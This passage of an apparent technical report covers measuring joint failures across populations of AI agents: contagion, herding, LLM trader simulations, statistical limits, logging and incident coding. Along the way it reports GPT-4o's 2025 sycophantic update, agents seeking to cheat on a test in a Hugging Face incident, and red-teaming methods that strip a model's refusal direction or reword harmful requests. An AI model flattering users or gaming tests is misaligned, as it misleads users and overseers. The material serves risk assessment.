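Dividing the population into isolated blocks limits the damage. At R = 2, four equal blocks reduce the largest outbreak from 80% of the population to 20%, provided it starts in only one block. The blocks must be isolated along every route by which a failure can spread. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, a failed agent compromises an average of 0.8 others through technical links and persuades another 0.4 to take the same harmful action. Neither route could sustain an outbreak alone, but together they make R = 1.2. This assumes that an agent persuaded by a message then spreads the failure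 by both routes.

### When agents copy one another

Agents may also adjust their behaviour partway towards what others are doing, which produces the multiplier 1/(1 − λ) in Nagaraj and Lee's model. If a shock does harm J to every agent directly and each copies a fraction λ of the peer average, the average harm L satisfies L = J + λL, so L = J/(1 − λ). When agents copy nine-tenths of the peer average, the average harm is ten times the direct harm. The formula has no upper limit, so it can describe losses but not the share of agents that fail when that share is close to 100%.

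When λ is constant, copying only amplifies a shock that already exists. Without a shock, the agents' separate errors average out in a large population, and copying raises the average harm but doesn't make some days much worse than others.

This changes if agents copy more under stress. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the agents have no model, prompt or tool in common, and each does an average of 0.15 units of harm on its own. They copy 10% of the peer average in normal conditions and 60% under stress, which occurs 3% of the time. Average harm is then 0.15/0.9 = 0.167 in normal conditions and 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 under stress, and adding agents does not narrow the gap. Harm rises across all the agents together because stress makes them all copy more. Stress changes only how much they copy one another, so a test of isolated agents would find no difference between normal and stressed conditions.

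Giving the agents different models does not help here, because their models already differ. Dividing them into separate groups helps, but the benefit grows slowly as groups are added. With 16 groups, expected shortfall over the worst 5% of cases is still 0.023 above the mean, compared with about 0.12 for a single group. This improvement also requires the groups to come under stress at different times, which is unlikely in a market-wide panic.

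These figures are illustrative and come from a preliminary paper. The conjecture about stress is untested, but Nagaraj and Lee suggest a way to test it. They report a 2025 experiment in which Hansen and Lee gave language models a herding task originally run on finance professionals. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, but instructions to maximise profit made the models somewhat more likely to follow the crowd. Repeating the experiment with tight deadlines or conflicting information would show whether λ rises. An assessor should use the prompts that operators actually deploy, because the instructions affect the result.

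### Markets of language-model traders

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* describes a live market simulation with one asset. The asset's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 a third of the way through and drops to 90 after two-thirds. The researchers mixed language-model traders with traders who buy and sell at random, and varied the language models' share from zero to 100%. Each run used one model family: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a Gemini 2.0 Flash model.

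With accurate information, more language-model traders kept the price closer to the true value. Every trader then saw eight comments each round, all with the false claim that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the error with only random traders. Every order had moved the price towards the true value under neutral comments, but only 54% of Haiku's orders, 68% of Gemini's and 42% of Sonnet's did so under the false ones. The traders' similar behaviour, which had helped when the shared information was right, caused the failure when it was wrong. Each condition had only three runs, but the effect is large and appears in all three model families.

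None of these runs mixed model families, so the study addresses only in theory whether mixing would help. It divides each trader's error into a part shared by its model family, a part shared by all traders and a part unique to that trader. Mixing families reduces the part shared within a family but not the part shared by all traders, which includes error from the false comments because every trader reads them.

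Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash would trade a single position, then had hundreds of cheap simulated traders act on those decisions. All three models sold everything after one fake headline. With 400 traders, the headline crashed the market in every run. Since models from three companies made the same choice, spreading the traders among them would have offered little protection against this headline.

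Other runs of the simulated market had no attacker and used agents whose model sells when prices fall. These agents deepened a crash the size of the 2010 US crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. The fake headline in the attack runs is a shared cause, while the deeper crash comes from agents reacting to a price that other traders have moved. The simulation could also compare remedies. The trading pause that US exchanges use did not start in any of 300 headline runs, but automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the models removed both effects.

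The two markets treat population size differently. In the first, the price responds to net orders divided by the number of agents, so doubling a population of identical traders does not change the price response. In Wang and Saxena's market, every agent's full sell order arrives within one decision cycle, and a few hundred agents are enough to cause a crash. An assessor has to check which rule fits the real system before using either market to draw conclusions about population size.

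### Conventions that no single agent prefers

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studied how groups settle on arbitrary conventions. In each interaction, two random agents from a population of 24 each chose a letter from the same list. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention a larger group. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. An older Llama model took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

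When the list had only two letters, Q and M, agents with no memory chose each about half the time, so an assessor who tested 10,000 fresh copies would have found no bias. Yet the populations tended to settle on one letter more often than the other. The bias came from how agents responded to experience. Llama 3.1 agents with one history of two failed matches chose M 85% of the time, but when the letters in that history were swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, agents as a whole already favoured M.

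Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always chose the other letter. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2%, about one agent in a population of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The models are now old, so these thresholds are a poor guide to current systems. All agents in each population also ran on the same model, and the researchers leave mixed populations to future work.

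Choosing the wrong letter is harmless, but the insurers' agents could similarly settle on rejecting claims that lack an optional form. This would be partly contagion and partly a common-mode failure, because the shared weights would give all the copies the same bias in how they respond to experience.

### Separating contagion from a shared cause

The total number of failures isn't enough to determine whether agents failed from a shared cause or influenced one another. Nagaraj and Lee make this point about aggregate data and recommend deliberately varying which agents can communicate. The simplest version applies the same shock to agents that can't communicate.

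For example, in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) simulated three banks with 50 depositors each, based on the US bank runs of March 2023. The first bank followed a scripted decline in every run. The researchers switched the routes to the second bank on or off, with 20 runs for each combination.

| Routes left open | Runs in which the second bank failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
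| News about the first bank | 5% |
| Messages between depositors | 5% |
| Customers with accounts at both banks | 20% |
| Shared customers and messages | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

With every route closed, the second bank never failed, so its failures in the other runs came from contagion. The routes also caused far more failures together than separately, so testing them one at a time would have missed most of the danger. But twenty runs give only rough figures. The 95% confidence interval for the 85% figure is about 62% to 97%, so the difference between the last two rows may be due to chance.

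The experiment is better evidence for the method than for how language models behave. The paper presents its full simulation, with GPT-4.1 mini as the depositors, for a single random seed. Replacing the model with a simple rule gave the same overall pattern, which suggests that the network and the banks' finances mattered more than the model.

The insurers' regulator could run a similar test. Suppose agents can read one another's case notes, and 60% of them fail after a false policy summary enters the shared library. Three explanations fit that figure, and two further tests would tell them apart:

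| Test | Shared cause only | Mostly contagion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents see the false summary, notes shared | 60% fail | 60% fail | 60% fail |
| All agents see it, notes cut off | 60% fail | 3% fail | 30% fail |
| No false summary, one faulty agent added, notes shared | Only that agent | A few agents, or about 57% | Usually a few agents |

The hypothetical figures in the last two columns come from a version of the outbreak equation that Nagaraj and Lee use when trouble starts in many places at once. If a share g fails directly, the total share F solves

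F = 1 − (1 − g) exp(−RF).

In the last column, g is 30% and R is 0.93. A single failure could not start a large outbreak at that R, but contagion still doubles the damage once the false summary has made 600 agents fail. An assessor therefore shouldn't dismiss contagion just because R is below 1.

Cutting communication can itself cause failures if agents need the notes to do their work. A better control replaces the live notes with notes recorded during a run without the shock, so the agents have the same amount to read but none of it carries the error. The assessor must also block indirect routes such as shared files and tool results, which spread the false contact list in the AI Village. In a market, the price is also an indirect route, so traders should see a recorded price that does not respond to their orders.

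### Simulated users, small populations and identical starts

A live simulation of a public service needs customers, and assessors often use language models to play them. Rajan and Ruaño compared GPT-4.1 mini with people in a laboratory bank-run experiment. The model changed its choices in the right direction as the banks became more fragile, but its answers varied less than people's. Simulated customers could therefore all panic at once when real ones would not, and the assessor might blame the agents for a failure the customers caused. Assessors could also miss a real failure. If Model A writes the test claims, they may lack the odd wording that makes Model A fail on real ones. Replaying real claims avoids both problems when the customer does not need to respond.

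Tests on small populations can overstate or understate the danger of contagion. A failure that stops after reaching ten agents affects 20% of a population of 50 but only 0.5% of a population of 2,000. But if every agent can read a shared message board and each reader has a 0.1% chance of repeating an error, then R, the average number of agents that repeat one agent's error, depends on the size of the population. With 20 agents, R is about 0.02 and the error rarely spreads. With 2,000, R is about 2 and an outbreak can reach 80% of them. The assessor should therefore measure the chance of transmission per contact, then calculate R from the number of contacts in the real system.

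Starting all the agents in the same state also adds correlation. In the simulated market in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, traders began with identical portfolios, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar times and reacted alike whichever model they used. The researchers identify this as the main source of the errors that all model families shared. The insurers' regulator could avoid the problem by starting each simulated agent with the caseload, memory and notes of a randomly chosen real agent.

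## How much testing rare joint failures require

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 copies of a model on the same 100 inputs and never sees all the copies fail on the same input. That is 100,000 runs, but only 100 observations of whether all the copies fail, one for each input. The most common statistical error in this work is to use the number of runs as the sample size. An evaluator who does so would claim with 95% confidence that the all-fail rate, W, is below 0.003%. With the correct sample size of 100, the upper limit is 2.95%, about a thousand times higher.

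What counts as one observation depends on the shared cause. If the cause is a faulty update, the update counts as one observation, however many claims the agents process while it is in force. Inputs can also come in groups, as in benchmarks with several questions about each passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that when the scores within a group are perfectly correlated, each group amounts to a single observation. Likewise, 500 burst-pipe claims from one frost provide little evidence about how the insurers' agents will handle the next frost.

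Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of this error. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each under two prompts. For the median model, the correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.744. Treating the five runs as independent therefore understates the variance by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.744, or about 4, and makes the confidence interval half as wide as it should be. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate. For someone who cares only about those 99 problems, the pooled interval is instead about twice as wide as it should be, but an assessor of deployed agents almost always cares about future inputs.

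### Limits when few or no joint failures occur

If every copy fails on a share W of inputs, the chance of drawing n inputs at random without a joint failure is (1 − W)ⁿ. The exact upper limit, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the value of W at which this chance falls to 5%:

W = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If no events occur in 100 inputs, the limit is 2.95%. To bring it below 0.1%, the evaluator needs 2,995 inputs without an event. If k events occur, the limit is the value of W at which k or fewer would occur only 5% of the time, so each event increases the number of inputs needed to reach the same limit.

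| To show that W is below | Inputs needed with no event | With one event | With two events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

The evaluator has to choose a column before testing starts. An evaluator who plans for 2,995 inputs, sees one event and then extends the test to 4,742 gives the population two chances to pass. A population with a true W of 0.1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

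Assessors can collect this many observations when each one is an input, but rarely when each one is a change to a shared component. If the insurers' filter supplier issues one update a week, it would take more than 57 years without an incident to show that fewer than one update in 1,000 disables every agent. For such causes, the assessor has to rely on stress tests and on records from many suppliers.

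The usual textbook interval, an estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, is useless here because its width is zero when no events are observed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such intervals are also unreliable in small evaluations with less extreme failure rates. Even a fair number of events leaves wide limits. For example, Chen's 17 all-wrong questions give a range for W of 3.0% to 8.1%.

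### Resampling by input

No simple exact formula exists for expected shortfall and most other measures of joint failure. An evaluator can instead use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data:

1. Draw as many inputs as the test contained, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the runs of each drawn input together.
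3. Recalculate the metric.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Zhou and colleagues also redraw the runs within each input. If inputs come in groups, such as claims from the same storm, the evaluator should draw whole groups.

The bootstrap can't replace the exact limit when no joint failures have been observed. If none of the 100 inputs produced one, no resample will contain one either, and the interval for W will run from zero to zero. The bootstrap also needs a reasonable number of independent inputs or groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 groups for a related method, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed for a 5% false-alarm rate have a rate of 8–12%. A stress test with five shocks is far below that minimum.

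### More inputs or more repeats

Testing new inputs usually improves an estimate of the average failure rate more than repeating old ones. With N inputs and R runs of each, the variance of the estimated average is (σ² + v/R) / N, where σ² is the variance of the failure rate between inputs and v is the average variance between runs of the same input. Repeats reduce only the v/R term. In Zhou and colleagues' data, even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%.

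If inputs cost nothing to obtain, one run of each is best. If a new input costs c and a run costs g, the best number of runs per input is

R = √(vc / σ²g).

Zhou and colleagues found v/σ² to be about 0.28. If a claims adjuster charges as much as 100 runs cost to establish the right answer for a new claim, the formula gives about five runs per claim. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar pattern on MMLU, a general knowledge test. For the same budget, running every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new questions first and then new wordings of the prompt.

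An assessor who wants W, however, needs repeated runs. Running 1,000 copies on each of 2,995 inputs would take almost three million runs, but as in an audit, the assessor can move on to the next input after the first success. If every run has a 1% chance of failing whatever the input, the whole test takes about 3,025 runs. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* that stopping at the first decisive outcome saves nothing in the worst case, where that outcome arrives only on the last permitted run. An assessor with a strict budget has to allow for that case.

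Testers can also do fewer runs and extrapolate. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Measuring that chance directly takes at least k runs per input. One minus the chance is W for k copies that fail independently given the same input. Kazdan and colleagues use fewer than k runs per input, fit a beta distribution to the inputs' success rates, and use it to calculate the chance for larger k. They give the next run to the input with the fewest successes so far, because inputs that copies often get right hardly affect W. When checked against 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, their predictions for up to 1,000 attempts were more accurate than those of earlier methods, some of which predicted success rates above 100%.

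The fitted curve assumes that every copy has some chance of succeeding on every input. If some inputs always defeat every copy, the curve's estimate of W becomes too low as copies are added, as does Chen's prediction from hidden scores. Kazdan and colleagues could not measure success rates below about one in 10,000, and small differences between very low success rates matter in large populations. If each copy fails on an input 99.9% of the time, all 1,000 copies fail in 37% of cases. If each fails 99.99% of the time, all 1,000 fail in 90% of cases.

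Estimating the distribution of the failing share requires a different split of the budget. Stopping at the first success would make the estimate unreliable, because an input that half the copies fail often passes its first run. Five runs are too few to tell whether more than 65% of a population would fail an input, since an input with a true failure rate of 50% produces at least four failures in five runs 19% of the time. With 50 runs, its observed failure rate exceeds 65% only about 2% of the time.

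Instead of running every input 50 times, the evaluator can first run each one five times and set aside those that never fail. An input with a failure rate of 65% would pass all five runs only about once in 190 attempts, so this step would rarely exclude it. The evaluator then runs each remaining input 50 more times. The final estimate should use only these new runs, because the evaluator selected the inputs for having failed in the first five.

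### Extrapolating to queries nobody has tested

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. For each query they estimate an elicitation probability, p, the chance that one sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. This is θ for a single query. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

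and sort the queries by score. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores of many distributions follow a simple pattern, in which the score that one query in n exceeds rises in a straight line with log n. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in rarity. One query in 10,000 would then have a p of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 at least 1.7%.

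The main experiment used four Claude models and 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 generated queries for each topic. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across the experiments, they extrapolated by up to three orders of magnitude. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4, a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value fit.

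Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a program can read directly from the model, because estimating small probabilities by repeated sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number needed. The method is to compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern associated with refusal and partly remove it. The altered model produces harmful answers much more often, and each is weighted to correct for this. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer.

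On five open models and 313 harmful requests, the weighted estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across harmful answers and two other kinds of behaviour, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so the accuracy of the lowest estimates remains unchecked. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

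Angell and colleagues then took a set of 7,725 reworded requests and used estimates for 30% of them to predict the worst of the other 70%, with good results. But the set contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, and they split it at random, so nearly every original request must have had rewordings in both parts. Predicting the worst of entirely new requests would be harder.

### From rare failures to simultaneous ones

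Both studies forecast rare failures across queries, not failures of many instances at once. If a million users each send a different query with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, and the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. But if 1,000 copies receive the same query and each has a 90% chance of failing on it, about 900 of them fail together.

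One of Jones and colleagues' measures, the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold, is close to what an assessor of joint failure needs. With the threshold at 65%, it equals the chance that a random query sent to a large population would make more than 65% of the instances fail. In tests where no query above the threshold had yet appeared, their forecasts of this share for thresholds between 10% and 90% were off by a factor of six or seven on average. These tests used the probability of a single keyword in an answer the researchers had already begun for the model, which may be easier to forecast than a real failure.

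To turn such a forecast into a rate of simultaneous failure, the assessor has to know how often many instances receive the same or closely related queries within the time window. The calculation also assumes that instances fail independently once the query is fixed, which contagion or a fault in a shared filter would violate. Finally, it assumes that the extrapolated line holds for values of p close to 1, although most of the evidence comes from much smaller values. This last assumption is especially risky for W, because 1,000 copies almost never all fail when p is 99% but usually do when p is 99.99%. Forecasts of the failing share are much less sensitive to it.

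### When test results stop applying

The exact limit holds only if the test inputs are a random sample of what the deployed instances receive. Suppose the test represents 99% of real inputs and brings the limit on W below 0.1%. If nothing is known about the remaining 1%, the instances might all fail on every one of those inputs, so the limit for the deployment is about 1.1%. Thousands more test inputs of the same kind would hardly lower that limit, so the assessor should spend the testing budget on finding out what the missing 1% contains.

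Random sampling is a poor guide to the risk from an adversary, even when the test inputs are representative. A one-in-a-million query may never appear in a test, but an attacker who finds it can send it to all 2,000 of the insurers' agents on the same morning. Finding one may not take much skill. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguard. With 100 attempts per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests, and to 61% when the researchers used the most effective of 25 rewordings. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers. For deliberate attacks, an assessor should report the highest failing share found and the effort spent searching, and not present W as a measure of security.

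Test data goes out of date when the provider updates the model. If the insurers' agents face one shared demand a day and the provider replaces the model every 60 days, each version yields at most 60 observations, and the lowest upper limit they can support for the joint failure rate is 4.9%. The evaluator should record the date and version of every run, because a limit calculated from several versions combined may not apply to the current one.

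Prior distributions, like the generic ones for alpha factors, can make up for scarce data, but they can also hide how little data there is. After 100 inputs without a joint failure, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit on W of 2.9%, close to the exact limit. An assessor who instead counts 998 clean inputs from the previous model version as if they came from the current one gets 0.27%. That low figure comes almost entirely from the old version's data, since the same prior gave 0.30% before the test began. An assessor who uses an informative prior should therefore report the limit before the test, the limit after it, and the exact limit from the new data alone.

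## Recording deployments and classifying incidents

A stress test can show that a faulty filter update would disable every agent, but only records from real use show how often such updates happen. Those records must include days when nothing went wrong and agents that encountered a fault but kept working.

### What to record

Each insurer in the regulator's population would log the following for every claim an agent handles:

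| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Identity | Codes for the agent, the operator and the claim, so that results on the same claim can be matched |
| Model and prompt | Exact version of each, with the randomness settings |
| Shared components | Version of the filter, document reader, tools and data feeds, plus the type of server |
| Time | Start and end of each action, and why the run ended |
| Task type | For example, burst pipe, theft or car repair |
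| Messages | What the agent read from other agents, and when |
| Failure label | Right, wrong or unchecked, and who or what decided |
| Severity | Money lost, or a grade of harm |
| Exposure | Whether the agent met a known fault, even if it did no harm |

For 2,000 agents, this produces 80,000 rows a day, which are easy to store. Labeling failures takes a lot of work because someone has to decide whether each rejection was wrong. Appeals are a poor substitute for this review because some claimants never appeal.

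Suppose the insurers can afford to have adjusters check 1,600 claims a day. They should check every claim handled by 40 randomly chosen agents. Spreading the checks over all 2,000 agents would cover less than one claim per agent on average, which is too few to identify failed agents, because an agent counts as failed only after four wrongful rejections in a day. With 40 agents, the estimate of the failing share has a standard error of up to about 8 percentage points, which is enough to tell an ordinary day from a disaster but not a failing share of 60% from one of 70%.

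Most metrics go wrong if the log omits uneventful cases:

| Metric | Fields it needs | If uneventful cases are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise correlation (ρ) | Both instances' results on the same demands | Usually too low |
| All-fail rate (W) | Results for all members on each demand, up to the first success | Too high, or impossible to calculate |
| Failing share | Number exposed and number failed in each time window | Too high, or impossible to calculate |
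| Beta factor (β) | Every component failure, marked as shared or not | Too high |
| Alpha factors | Group size and number failed in every event, including single failures | Joint failures look too common |
| Expected shortfall | Failing share in every window, with severity if the loss is in money | Too high |

### What a missing denominator does

The four pumps described earlier had 90 single failures and ten joint ones, which gave a β of 0.224. If staff had reported only the joint failures, β would be 1. The share of events that disabled all four pumps would rise from 2% to 20%. The estimated probability of losing all four would rise from 0.069% to 0.31%, even if the estimate used the correct failure rate for a single pump.

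Missing records of successes distort ρ in the other direction. If two models each fail on 10% of demands and fail together on 5.5%, ρ is 0.5. A log that keeps only the demands on which at least one model failed would contain 14.5% of the total. Within that log, each model fails 69% of the time and both fail 38% of the time, less than the 48% expected if their failures were independent. The calculated ρ is −0.45, so two models that tend to fail together would look like good backups for each other.

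Nuclear engineers had the same difficulty. The NRC criticised an earlier industry collection of reactor failures for lacking detail on independent failures, and the NRC's own database now stores both independent and common-cause failures.

### What providers collect and publish

Providers already collect some of these fields. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checks a new version of a ChatGPT model with automated tests, staff trials and a release to a small number of users. OpenAI then looks at those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers and usage patterns. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the company used benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. After these checks missed faults, Anthropic said it would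 also run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

To protect privacy, Anthropic restricts engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not reported, and this made the 2025 faults harder to reproduce. But estimating joint failure requires counts, which a provider can produce without anyone reading the conversations. A program could label each conversation, add it to a tally for that hour, model version and server type, and then discard the text.

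However, a provider cannot apply a new label to conversations it has deleted. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) before April 2025, so a tally from that month would probably not have included it. Keeping a small random sample of encrypted conversations for a few months would let the provider count newly labeled incidents in past conversations.

Companies publish much less than they collect. Their status pages mainly record when an investigation began and which products it concerned, and they publish detailed accounts of only some incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has called on AI companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth. METR had already documented dozens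 of incidents across the major companies. To calculate an incident rate, however, an assessor would also need to know how many agents did similar work without incident.

### How nuclear analysts code an event

US nuclear analysts work from written failure reports. They read each account, remove duplicates and check it against the NRC's four criteria for a common-cause event:

1. At least two components failed, were degraded, or had a fault that would have made them fail if needed.
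2. The failures were close enough in time to put the safety function in doubt.
3. They had a single shared cause and a coupling mechanism.
4. They happened inside the boundary that the analysts had drawn around the component.

The first criterion includes hidden faults, so an insurer's agent with the faulty filter would count even if none of its claims that day contained a photograph.

Analysts treat cascades separately. If a closed valve cuts off a pump's water and damages the pump, the risk model should represent that link directly. The same applies when several pumps lose electric power. Similarly, the assessor can model an outage at an AI provider as the loss of a service that the agents need, instead of including it in β.

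The analyst then records a cause. This is usually the proximate cause, the most obvious condition that led to the failure, because utilities often have to file a report before they have found the root cause. The coding guide separates conditioning events, which leave a component vulnerable, from trigger events, which make it fail. The analyst must code the coupling factor separately. Wishart and colleagues report that in 434 US events from 1997 to 2020, most causes appeared with several coupling factors, so an analyst can't infer one from the other.

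Analysts also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Of 164 common-cause events from 2006 to 2020, 53 involved settings that had drifted outside their permitted range. Wishart and colleagues suggest removing these events from the data, because the equipment may still have worked.

### Building the impact vector

The impact vector combines the degree of impairment, the timing and the strength of the shared cause. Suppose one of three pumps fails to start. Inspectors later find the same kind of damage in a second pump and judge that it would have failed in half of real emergencies. The third is sound. If this was a single event, the impact vector is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), which lists the probabilities that zero, one, two or three pumps failed.

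But the analyst is only 80% sure that the two faults had the same cause and overlapped in time. (The NRC's method has one factor for timing and one for shared cause, and 80% is their product.) The other 20% goes to the possibility of two separate events, one with the vector (0, 1, 0, 0) and the other with (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The weighted total is

0.8 × (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1, 0, 0) + 0.2 × (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) = (0.1, 0.7, 0.4, 0).

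The entries add up to 1.2 because there is a 20% chance that the report describes two events. Analysts add the vectors from all reports to get the counts for the alpha-factor calculation, so those counts are often not whole numbers.

When a report supports several readings, or reviewers disagree, analysts assign each reading its own vector and a weight, then record the weighted average of the vectors. This preserves uncertainty that choosing a single reading would hide.

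For 2,000 instances, the vector would have 2,001 entries, too many to fill in sensibly. An assessor can instead use bands for the share of instances that fail, such as under 1%, 1–10%, 10–65% and over 65%.

### Three incidents, coded

First-hand accounts of three incidents contain enough information to attempt this coding, but each lacks at least one of the numbers it requires.

| | GPT-4o update | Anthropic's routing fault | Hugging Face attack |
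|---|---|---|---|
| Proximate cause | A change in training | Requests sent to the wrong servers | Agents looking for ways to cheat on a test |
| Coupling factor | Shared weights | Shared request routing | Shared weights, tasks and message board |
| Dates | April 24–29, 2025 | From August 5, 2025; fixed on all platforms by September 18 | July 8–13, 2026 |
| Exposed | All GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT after the rollout | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Tens of thousands of agents launched; about 1,200 used the board |
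| Failed | Not published | Not published | About 700 |

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

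This was a common-mode failure without contagion, because one change in the weights reached every conversation and the conversations did not affect one another. The cause is harder to code because, in OpenAI's early assessment, several training changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. A database that allows only one cause per event would lose that information.

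Nobody outside OpenAI can work out what share failed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but that figure doesn't show how many of them used GPT-4o on those days or received a harmful answer. A question about unit conversion, for example, probably got the same answer as before. The public record is therefore enough to count one event with nearly total exposure, but not to estimate an impact vector.

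A log that used user ratings to label failures would have recorded many of them as successes, because users in the trial before the launch seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the trial results were good. To estimate the share of answers that failed, the company could afterwards run both versions on a random sample of stored conversations and have reviewers mark the harmful answers without knowing which version produced them.

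### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

Three separate faults degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. None of them involved a change to the model's weights, so a log that recorded only the model's name would have shown nothing unusual.

The first began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests until August 29, when a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent more traffic to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. In nuclear terms, the routing error was a conditioning event, and the load-balancing change made its effects much worse. An analyst who coded only the later change would date the start of the incident more than three weeks too late.

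The share affected depends heavily on whether an assessor counts users or requests, and on which platforms are included. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted. The rate per request could still have been low. If each message had an independent 1% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 36 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message. In practice the chances were not independent, because a server that had handled one request was likely to receive the follow-ups too, which concentrated the harm on fewer people. The affected share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so an assessor who pooled the platforms would underestimate the effect on Anthropic's direct customers.

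All these percentages count misrouted requests, which are exposures. Anthropic notes that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, but does not report how many misrouted requests received a bad answer. In the worst hour, this fault caused at most 16% of requests to fail, and possibly far fewer.

The second fault sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. Anthropic reports which models were affected and when, but not the share of requests affected.

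The third fault calls for a weighted impact vector. Errors in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, sometimes made the system drop the most likely next word. The problem stayed hidden until late August, when Anthropic removed an earlier workaround. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5, but its accounts of Opus 3 differ. *Model output quality* (2025), a status-page entry, stated on September 12 that Anthropic had identified an effect on Opus 3. In the postmortem five days later, Anthropic said only that the fault could have affected some Opus 3 requests. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

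Suppose three analysts treat these three models as a group. One counts only Haiku as affected, one counts Haiku and Opus, and one counts all three. The team gives these readings weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The impact vector, which lists the weights for zero, one, two and three affected models, is then (0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The weights are invented, but a later analyst could see them and change them if better evidence appeared. Because the vector counts models, it cannot be used to estimate what share of instances failed.

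### The attack on Hugging Face

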